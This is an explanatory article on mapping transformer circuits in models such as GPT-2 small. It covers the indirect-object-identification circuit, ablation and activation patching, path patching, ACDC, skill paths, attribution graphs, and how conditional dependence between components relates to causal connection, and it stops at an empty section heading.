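# Mapping Transformer Circuits as Branching Graphs from Conditional Dependence Between Components

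## What are circuits, components and ablations?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by studying the computations inside it. For language models, researchers usually describe a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim produces a specific behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Information rarely flows through a circuit in a single line. One part feeds several later parts, and several parts feed the same output, so a drawing of the circuit has branches that split and rejoin. To find these branches, researchers mostly overwrite the output of one or more parts while the network runs and measure how the prediction changes. How much one part matters can depend on whether another part still works, and this dependence is a clue to how the branches join.

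### From residual stream to graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors in proportion to the weights, and sends the result to the current position. A head "attends" to the positions where its weights are large. Only the heads move information between token positions.

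All of these parts work on a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A head or an MLP block reads the stream through a linear map, does its computation, and adds the result back in. If x is the stream at one position as it enters a layer, then

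- after the attention block, x′ = x + (the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads);
- after the MLP block, x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum with one term for the token vector, one for each head and one for each MLP block. However, layer normalisation rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding, so the size of each term depends somewhat on all the others.

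The input to a head in layer 9 is also a sum, with one term from each earlier component. One can therefore draw the model as a computational graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. Edges run only from earlier computations to later ones, so the graph has no loops. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the examples here, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.

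Heads and MLP blocks are the most common nodes, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also lists whole layers, single neurons and sparse features as nodes that researchers have used. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations at one point in the model. The SAE learns a long list of directions in activation space, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, so most features are zero on any given input. A whole head or neuron may respond to several unrelated things, whereas researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property of the text. They can overwrite a feature just as they overwrite a head. However, using features makes the graph much larger, and the few active features seldom add up exactly to the original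 vector, which leaves a remainder that belongs to no node.

Running the graph on the same prompt gives the same activations and logits every time, and token sampling starts only after the forward pass ends. So the probability that a head is active, or that it is active given that another head is, can only be a frequency over prompts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports success rates for interventions on GPT-2 small over 2,048 pairs of prompts. Different pairs could give different rates for the same model. The next-token probabilities from the softmax are also fixed for any one prompt, and only their average over prompts depends on which prompts the researcher picked.

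### Mary, John and the 2022 circuit

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced through GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object. The competing name is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

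They scored the model by the logit margin (their term is logit difference), the logit of the correct name minus that of the competing name. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean margin was 3.56, and the correct name had a higher logit than the competing name 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because that name also competes with every other token in the vocabulary. These figures can vary between studies of the same model and task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a margin of 2.57.

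Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue for using the margin rather than probability because it fits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the margin, whatever the other components do. Measured by probability, the same component might look important or negligible, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The margin also cancels the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that only detects that some name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that when the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong name, any damage that pushes its output towards uniform guessing raises the margin, which can look like a recovery.

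Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Miller and colleagues insert the words "is alleged to", a fair reminder that a circuit is a hypothesis. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 has 26 attention heads in seven groups. The table lists each head as layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
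|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token just after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repetition signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
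| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take on the name movers' role when an experimenter removes those heads |

Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "John" is a repeat, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and name movers copy the remaining name. Some of these labels have stronger evidence than others. Wang and colleagues tested whether each name mover's weights would copy an arbitrary name into the model's top five predictions. All three did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backups are defined more loosely, as the heads outside every other group whose effect exceeded a 2% threshold once the name movers were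 removed. Wang and colleagues call that choice arbitrary. The circuit contains no MLP blocks, which they left running as normal throughout and did not try to explain.

GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude below the state of the art in 2022, but researchers keep returning to the IOI circuit because it gives them something close to an answer key for testing new methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes IOI among its circuit-finding tasks, with 10,000 prompts in each split of the data. Gong and colleagues start from the three name movers and test whether their method finds the eight backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses IOI as an outside check on a measure first developed on models about a hundred times larger. The stated reason is that others had already settled the roles of the heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses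 sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% above, presumably because its score requires more than ranking the correct name above the one competing name.

The IOI circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that "finds" it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which gives the main groups of heads but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

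### Ablation and patching

An ablation replaces a component's output with a value that should carry none of its information about the task. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt.

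Ablating with a mean or a resampled value removes only the information that varies across the chosen set of prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", rather than over IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the duplicate token heads detect. They also averaged within each template to keep the grammar of the sentence intact. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score can change greatly with such choices.

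The three-name sentence is a corrupted prompt, which means it resembles the clean prompt but lacks the feature under study. In activation patching, an experimenter copies activations from the model's run on one of these prompts into its run on the other, in either direction.

In noising, also called resample ablation, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and saves the chosen component's output, then runs the clean prompt with the saved output in place of the component's own. The later layers recompute, and the experimenter measures the margin. If the margin collapses, the behaviour depended on the clean activation.

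In denoising, the experimenter does the reverse, inserting an activation saved from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. If the model then gives the right answer, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric. A patched activation from a late layer already reflects the clean outputs of every component before it. Denoising a late component may therefore restore the answer even while the earlier components that produced its input remain corrupted, which makes those earlier components appear to contribute nothing.

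A corrupted prompt can change some information and preserve the rest. Wang and colleagues used such prompts to test whether the four S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name or its position, and found that both matter but position matters more. They took the heads' outputs from altered prompts and patched them into normal IOI runs, where the margin was 3.55 without patching. When the altered prompt had random new names in the same positions, the margin fell to 2.45. When it had the original names but with the two in the opening clause swapped, the margin fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John".

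### Judging a circuit

To test a circuit C, Wang and colleagues let the heads inside it run normally and mean-ablate every head outside it. They write F(C) for the resulting average margin and F(M) for the average margin of the whole model M. Three criteria are based on F.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin of 3.56. Later work often reports this percentage directly, and *MIB* computes it for circuits of many sizes and aggregates the results.

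A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit but doesn't know the other exists. Completeness is a stricter criterion, which requires the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In the example, if K is the sub-circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still answers correctly. The resulting difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

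Nobody can run this test in full, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the gap. Their circuit did well on the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found subsets with large gaps, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion. They also built a naive circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would look better on faithfulness alone, but its behavior diverged from the model's as soon as they removed whole groups of heads.

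The entire network is trivially faithful and complete, so a minimality criterion is used to exclude nodes that contribute nothing. It requires that for every node v in the circuit there is some set K of other nodes such that, once K has been removed, removing v as well noticeably changes F. Every node of the 2022 circuit passed, though for the weakest the change was only about 1% of the original margin. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest one that could perform the task, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim that it is.

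## How is a circuit drawn as a graph with branches?

### Three drawings of one model

A simple example is a small transformer with no MLP blocks and two layers, with heads A and B in the first layer and C and D in the second. Researchers draw such a model in three ways, which look very different but represent computations with the same output.

The residual drawing follows the code and shows the residual stream as a single line that every head reads from and writes to. It is compact, but it doesn't show whether C uses anything A wrote, because A's output has by then merged with everything else in the stream.

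The factorised drawing, which is the computational graph described earlier, replaces the single line with separate edges. A and B each have one incoming edge, from the embedding. C and D each read the sum of the embedding, A's output and B's output, so they have three incoming edges each. The output sums five terms, so it has five incoming edges, which brings the total to 13.

The researcher draws the treeified graph backwards from the output. Wherever a component feeds more than one node, the researcher copies it and everything upstream of it until each of those nodes has its own copy. A feeds C, D and the output, so the tree has three copies of A. It also has three copies of B and nine copies of the embedding. Each copy of the embedding starts exactly one path. One path skips both layers, four go through a single head, and four go through two heads.

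The nine paths do not make separate contributions that add up to the output, because C still combines its three inputs before it computes its attention weights. The effect of the path through A and C can therefore depend on what reaches C from B. The tree only lets an experimenter change what enters along one path without changing what enters along the others.

Miller and colleagues match a type of ablation to each drawing. Adding a third layer with heads E and F makes the difference easier to see and brings the number of paths to 27.

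| Ablation | What the experimenter replaces | Paths affected |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | A's output, for every component that reads it | 9 of 27 |
| Edge from A to C | A's output as C receives it | 3 of 27 |
| Branch through A, C and E | The input to that one path | 1 of 27 |

Ablating a node is the least selective of these, since every later component receives the changed output. If only the edge from A to C is ablated, D, E, F and the output still receive A's real output, but C's resulting output is still passed on along three routes. Only a branch ablation separates those routes, and it applies only to whole paths from input to output.

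Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested its faithfulness by ablating nodes. That test leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those the drawing leaves out. The circuit's good faithfulness score is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the branches between them.

### Counting the paths

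At each layer of an attention-only model, a path can skip the layer or pass through one of its h heads, so a model with L layers has (1 + h)^L paths. Two layers of two heads give 3² = 9 paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its heads alone give 13^12 paths, or about 2.3 × 10^13. Testing each of these once on one prompt would take about 740 years at a thousand ablations per second. Including the MLP blocks doubles the options at every layer and brings the total to about 9.5 × 10^16 paths.

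*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines an edge by its source, its destination and which of the destination's inputs it enters. The input must be specified because an attention head has three. The query and key inputs together determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies from there. When these inputs are counted separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 enter heads, 1,014 enter MLP blocks and 157 enter the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 32,000.

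A computer can test 32,000 edges one at a time but not every combination of them, because the number of possible subsets has 9,781 digits. Researchers have instead either tested a hypothesis about a few paths or pruned edges one by one, accepting that the result depends on the order of pruning.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their work on IOI, to measure how one head affects a particular input of another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths in any computational graph. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections around both:

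G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Treeifying the network amounts to giving each appearance its own label:

G(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

Suppose a researcher believes that f₁ does not depend on the output of f₀. Only x₁ passes through f₀ and then f₁, so the researcher sets x₁ to a different prompt c and keeps the reference prompt r everywhere else. The network then computes f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r, which should equal the original output if the researcher is right. Ablating the node f₀ would have put f₀(c) in both places, so a change in the output could also have come from f₀'s direct effect on it.

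The general procedure has four steps:

1. State which paths are important.
2. Expand the graph into a tree, so that every path has its own copy of the input.
3. Feed the reference prompt to the important paths and one counterfactual prompt to all the others.
4. Compare the result with the unaltered output, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by dividing the average change by the change from replacing the input on every path, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 100% means the supposedly unimportant paths made no difference. At 0%, the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters, and a bad enough hypothesis can score below zero.

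They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" appears in a text and " N" appears again later, the model should predict "athan". In the standard account, two kinds of head do this, and both also appear in the IOI circuit. A previous token head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. In a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, the attention patterns suggested that there were one previous token head and two induction heads.

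The account implies that the value input of the induction heads should need only the token at the position being read, the query input only the current token, and the key input only the output of the previous token head. On ordinary web text, these claims scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, and together they scored 28.2%, where 0% now means that the induction heads don't matter. The textbook drawing therefore leaves out most of what flows into these heads, at least by a measure that counts every increase or decrease in the loss on a token. Averaging the signed changes would let improvements on some tokens cancel damage on others, which would make the drawing look better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the failures to refine their hypotheses.

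Causal scrubbing, which Miller and colleagues credit to a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues, uses the same tree but tests a stronger claim. The researcher has to state which branches are important and what information each one carries. For example, in a model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced, the hypothesis might be that one branch only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The experimenter runs that branch on a different string, chosen at random from those that give the same answer to this check. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should stay about the same. If the branch also depends on whether the string starts with an opening bracket, performance should fall, although the drop may be very small when the stated property and the one the branch actually uses nearly always agree.

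Because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, Miller and colleagues consider this approach often intractable and leave it out of their experiments. In practice, a researcher can give one shared input to all the paths that the hypothesis doesn't name, but this requires having a hypothesis first, and the amount of computation depends on how detailed it is.

### ACDC and backward pruning

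Conmy and colleagues automated the search itself. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), needs a computational graph, a set of clean prompts with matching corrupted ones, and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph and order the nodes so that the output comes first.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Cut an edge provisionally by feeding the node the source's output from the corrupted prompt.
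3. Measure how far the pruned graph's next-token probabilities have moved from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If cutting the edge increases the divergence by less than τ, leave it cut. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next node, until none remain.

Working backwards saves effort because once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the output through it, so its incoming edges are removed too. The remaining graph doesn't have to be a tree, since its paths can both split and merge.

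Once ACDC cuts an edge, that edge stays cut during later tests. An edge's score is therefore the effect of removing it, conditional on the edges already removed. If either of two edges is enough on its own (an OR gate), ACDC may remove whichever it tests first, after which the other becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing changed their results.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on several circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One of them handles prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier work had found all 68, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit. Results on other tasks were less consistent. On IOI, the algorithm missed the negative name mover heads when it optimised the logit margin, and with the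 KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. An algorithm that keeps whatever helps the score will tend to remove branches that work against the answer. Performance also depended on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison, as their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, some of which may not belong.

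### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, an AAAI conference paper, argue against judging connections one at a time, because a chain of components may matter as a whole even when a test of each link is misleading. They point to two known problems with counterfactual tests. In preemption, a backup would have produced the same effect, so removing the actual cause changes nothing. In non-transitivity, A affects B and B affects C, yet A makes no difference to C. They also object that circuits from real text include connections for other abilities that the same text requires.

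Chen and colleagues say that path patching has the same weakness because it still intervenes on a single node or edge. This criticism applies more to the original version, which uses one sending head and chosen receivers, than to the general version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which changes the input to an entire path.

Their own method has three steps. It begins by rewriting each layer of GPT-2 small as a sum of 29 components, so that paths through the same MLP block can be separated. An MLP is not linear, and its response to a sum is not the sum of its responses. They deal with this by adding a compensation term:

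mlp(attn(x) + x) = mlp(attn(x)) + mlp(x) + compensation

If the MLP squared its input, then (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and the compensation term would be 2ab. The decomposition is exact for any function because the compensation term is defined as whatever is left over. But 2ab is the part that depends on both inputs at once, and Chen and colleagues leave compensation terms out of the paths in their graph. The method therefore isolates paths, but its graph omits part of the dependence between components that motivated the method.

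The next step is to run ACDC on small batches of prompts, which produces many circuit graphs instead of one average graph. The last step is to compare each original text with two altered versions: a background text in which the skill isn't needed, and a self text that contains only the final token. A path counts as evidence for a skill when it appears in the original text's graph but not in the graph of either altered version. Chen and colleagues calculate how often this happens for each path and keep the paths above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.6 to 0.7 give the best trade-off.

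They collected more than 10,000 samples for three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, where the model imitates examples in its prompt. Their main result is that the paths for more complex skills contain much of the paths for simpler ones. The table shows the share of edges found for one skill that also appear in another, first for plain ACDC circuits and then for skill paths pruned with ACDC.

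| Edges of | Also found in | ACDC circuits | Skill paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Previous token | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning | Previous token | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| In-context learning | Induction | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Greater-than | Previous token | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Greater-than | Induction | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the overlap between the greater-than task and induction stays low, and the two have little to do with each other. This is some evidence against the explanation that keeping only frequent paths raises the overlap between any two skills. Four other pruning methods gave a similar pattern.

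The ablation results are harder to interpret. After Chen and colleagues removed the 325 to 622 paths of a skill, the model produced its original token on at most 8% of samples, compared with 18% to 30% after they removed 500 random paths. But removing the paths of any one skill ruined the output for every type of sample. This may be because complex skills are built on simple ones, or because all the samples rely on a few indispensable paths, and the experiment includes no unrelated skill that should have survived. The random paths aren't an ideal control either, since only the skill paths were selected for appearing in most samples.

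There is also some doubt about how these numbers were produced. The preprint, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), describes a different pruning step, a greedy search with zero ablation that only requires the top prediction to stay the same. Yet both versions report identical removal results and numbers of removed paths. The text of the conference paper also places the previous token skill in layers 0 to 2, while its list of the busiest components for that skill includes two in layer 11. Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and acknowledge that their method needs to be tried on other models and skills.

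### Graphs for a single prompt

A graph averaged over prompts can combine branches that never operate together. Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) avoid this by tracing the computation behind one output on one prompt. Their nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the MLP blocks' outputs using sparse features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar graph can be drawn with the model's own MLP neurons, without any extra training.

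The mathematics relies on a local simplification. For the prompt in question, Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function at the values they actually took. What remains is close to linear, and they can trace contributions backwards through it with gradients. Three quantities define the drawing:

- A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation.
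- The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target's activation with respect to it.
- The flow along an edge is its strength, divided by the target's activation and multiplied by the target's score.

If a target neuron has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, and a source accounts for 1 of the 4, the flow along the edge is 0.5.

The gradient between two neurons can measure only the direct effect of one on the other, or it can measure the total effect, which includes influence that passes through other neurons. If s feeds t both directly and through u, an edge from s to t based on the total effect counts the route through u a second time, because the graph already has edges from s to u and from u to t. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, edges based on direct effects gave the most faithful circuits.

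Those tests used subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges instead, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A circuit with few components can still have a very dense graph, and one with 100,000 edges is too large for a person to read.

The graphs that people do read come from further selection. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 with transcoder features in a different model. To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied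 each group's activations by a chosen factor. Every group except "state" changed the top prediction, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. These experiments are decent evidence for each group's role, but they don't test the individual edges in the graph.

Freezing the attention weights also hides a type of branch, because the graph can then show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and a graph built this way would not show that effect.

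### Branches with shared sources

Each component depends on several others, and each of those on several more, so a graph of a single prediction seems likely to grow very quickly as one traces it backwards. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a preprint from September, Oskin (2026) measured whether it does. His main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small and 46,080 components, each one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head.

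Oskin begins with the components that supply 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit, typically 53 of them. For each neuron in this set, he finds the earlier components that supply 90% of its input, and repeats this for those components until there is nothing left to follow. The count went from 53 to 336 and stopped at 736 after six levels, which is 1.6% of the model's components. A neuron typically draws on about a dozen sources, and if every branch had split into twelve new ones, the sixth level would have contained about 13 million nodes, nearly 300 times the number of components in the model.

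Different neurons draw on many of the same sources. In one example, the model predicts "likely" after a sentence about a second Brexit referendum that ends "looking more and more". A neuron in layer 4 feeds one neuron in layer 7 and another in layer 9, and both contribute to the prediction. A tree would show the layer 4 neuron twice. Because neurons share sources, multiplying the size of the first level by the number of sources per neuron overstated the size of the measured two-level graph in all 18 models, by a factor of 1.6 to 9.8 with a median of 3.6.

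These counts cover one token position. Oskin includes attention channels as sources but doesn't follow them, because they lead to earlier positions. Attention makes up between a third and three fifths of the finished graphs, so the full history of a prediction must include more than 736 components. Not following attention channels may also explain some of the overstatement, since a simple multiplication assumes that they branch too.

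The edges seem to be causal. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources reduced its activation to 0.34 of its normal value, while removing eight random earlier components left it almost unchanged. But the whole graph was no better at reproducing predictions than a list of the same number of top contributors to the logit, chosen without regard to how they were connected. Oskin's main model gave the same token on 60% of 150 predictions when he kept only the components in the graph, and on 65% when he kept only those in the list. An earlier comparison had favoured the graph by 54% to 32%, but it used only 28 predictions, too few to be reliable.

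A tree represents a circuit well when no component feeds more than one other, which is plausible for a short chain or a hypothesis about two or three heads. A tree also works well for specifying an intervention on one path, since the separate copies show exactly which input the experimenter will change. In a larger circuit, the copies become misleading. The model has only one layer 4 neuron where the tree shows two, and on any normal run both components that read from it receive the same activation. Path patching can give them activations from different prompts, but no real prompt puts the model in that state. Only a graph with merging paths shows that the two branches share a source and may therefore vary together across prompts, even if neither feeds the other.

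## When does conditional dependence between two components imply a connection?

Two components can vary together across prompts because one feeds the other, because both read from a third, or because of how the researcher picked the prompts. The graph should include an edge between them only if one feeds the other.

In a loose sense, nearly every component of a transformer feeds nearly every later one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a set of deterministic equations, one for each variable, and counts A as a parent of B if changing A changes B for at least one setting of all the other variables. That setting doesn't have to occur on any real prompt. Almost any head in GPT-2 small therefore passes this test for almost any head in a later layer, because the later head reads a sum that includes the earlier head's output. In a circuit, a connection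 from A to B has the narrower meaning that A's output affects B on the prompts under study.

### Four quantities

Let A be a component in an earlier layer than B, and let each count as active when it exceeds some cutoff. For an SAE feature the natural cutoff is zero. For a head the researcher has to choose one, such as an attention weight of 0.5 on a particular token. Four quantities are then easy to confuse:

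- The co-activation rate, P(B active | A active), answers the question "If I see that A is active, how likely is it that B is active too?"
- The ablated rate, P(B active | do(A ablated)), answers "How often is B active if I switch A off on every prompt?" The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it.
- The failure overlap is the share of prompts on which ablating B breaks the answer, among those on which ablating A breaks it. It answers "Do the same prompts rely on both components?"
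- The conditional effect is the further damage from ablating B once A is already ablated. It answers "What does B contribute to a model without A?"

Each number needs its own baseline. A co-activation rate of 0.7 means little if B is active on 70% of all prompts. The baseline for the ablated rate is B's rate in unaltered runs on the same prompts. For the failure overlap, it is the share of all prompts on which ablating B breaks the answer. For the conditional effect, F(M without A) − F(M without A and B), it is B's effect in the intact model, F(M) − F(M without B). Gong and colleagues use this kind of comparison to look for backups.

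The quantities also need different experiments. Co-activation rates for every pair of components come from one ordinary run per prompt. Ablated rates need a further run for each component ablated. With the 46,080 components Oskin counts, that would mean as many extra runs per prompt, which is why statistics over recorded activations are attractive despite their weaknesses. The failure overlap requires ablating the two components in separate runs of the same prompt, and the conditional effect requires ablating both in the same run.

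*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability evidence by Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Replacing the output of head 9.6 with its output from another run is an intervention. A counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as what answer the model would have given to a prompt it has already answered if an activation had been different. The paper argues that counterfactual claims require a model of how unobserved variables would have responded, and that most "counterfactual" claims in the field rest on interventional evidence.

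For an ablation on one prompt the gap is small, because researchers can run the same prompt again. They can run it once with A ablated and once with B ablated, so they can measure the failure overlap, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The objection is stronger when researchers generalize from the prompts they tested to text in general.

### Seeing a component silent and silencing it

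In an invented example, a head Z fires on the 20% of prompts that repeat a name. Two later heads, A and B, both read Z. Each fires with probability 0.9 when Z is active and 0.05 when it isn't, independently of the other once Z's state is given. These probabilities stand for other details that vary from prompt to prompt. B makes no use of A's output. This arrangement, A ← Z → B, is a fork, and it gives:

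- P(B) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and the same for A
- P(A and B) = 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.164
- P(B | A active) = 0.164 / 0.22 = 0.745
- P(B | A silent) = (0.22 − 0.164) / 0.78 = 0.072
- P(B | do(A ablated)) = 0.22

Observing that A is inactive lowers the estimated probability that B is active from 0.22 to 0.072, but ablating A leaves it at 0.22. Without intervention, A's state is evidence about Z, which is active on 82% of the prompts where A is active and on less than 3% of those where A is inactive. Ablation switches A off regardless of Z's state, so Z is still active on 20% of the prompts and B is active as often as before.

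The other two quantities depend on how the model uses A and B. The table gives all four, first for a model that answers correctly when at least one head fires, then for one that answers correctly only when both fire.

| Quantity | One head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation rate | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Ablated rate | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Failure overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional effect of B on accuracy | 0.22 | 0 |

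If either head is enough, ablating A breaks only the prompts where A fires alone, and ablating B breaks only those where B fires alone, so no prompt fails under both ablations. If both heads are necessary, the two ablations break the same prompts. The failure overlap therefore goes from none to complete, even though A and B aren't connected in either model, because it depends on how their outputs combine downstream. Only the ablated rate, which stays at 0.22, is relevant to whether A feeds B.

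Ablation needs assumptions too. *Position* (2026) lists three for activation patching: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric captures the property of interest. It points out that Wang and colleagues did not state that their circuit includes all the causal pathways. They could hardly have done so, since their own completeness test had found gaps. The assumption about dormant circuits matters most in the fork, because if ablating A activated another component that feeds B, B's rate would change even though A contributes nothing to B in normal operation.

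A researcher who only has recordings can still reach the right conclusion about this fork by holding Z fixed. Among prompts where Z is active, B fires on 90% whether or not A does, and among prompts where Z is inactive, B fires on 5% either way. Statisticians say Z screens off A from B. A narrow set of prompts can hold Z fixed by accident. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so Z would be active on all of them, and the dependence between A and B would disappear from the data even though it is strong on ordinary text.

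Screening off works only if the researcher measures Z accurately. Suppose the recording of Z is wrong on a random 10% of prompts. Among the prompts where Z is recorded as active, B fires on 88% of those where A is active and 21% of those where A is silent. A and B still look connected, even after the researcher controls for the recorded values of Z, their shared source. Graphs estimated from SAE activations are vulnerable to this error because a feature may only roughly track the property it seems to represent.

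A similar weakness affects probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora imagines a model with a separate internal slot for each word in its vocabulary. A large enough probe could tell nouns from other words by memorising which slots hold nouns, even if the model never used the distinction. A successful probe shows only that the model could use the information. Testing whether it does requires changing the activation and seeing what happens.

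### Dropping the wrong answers

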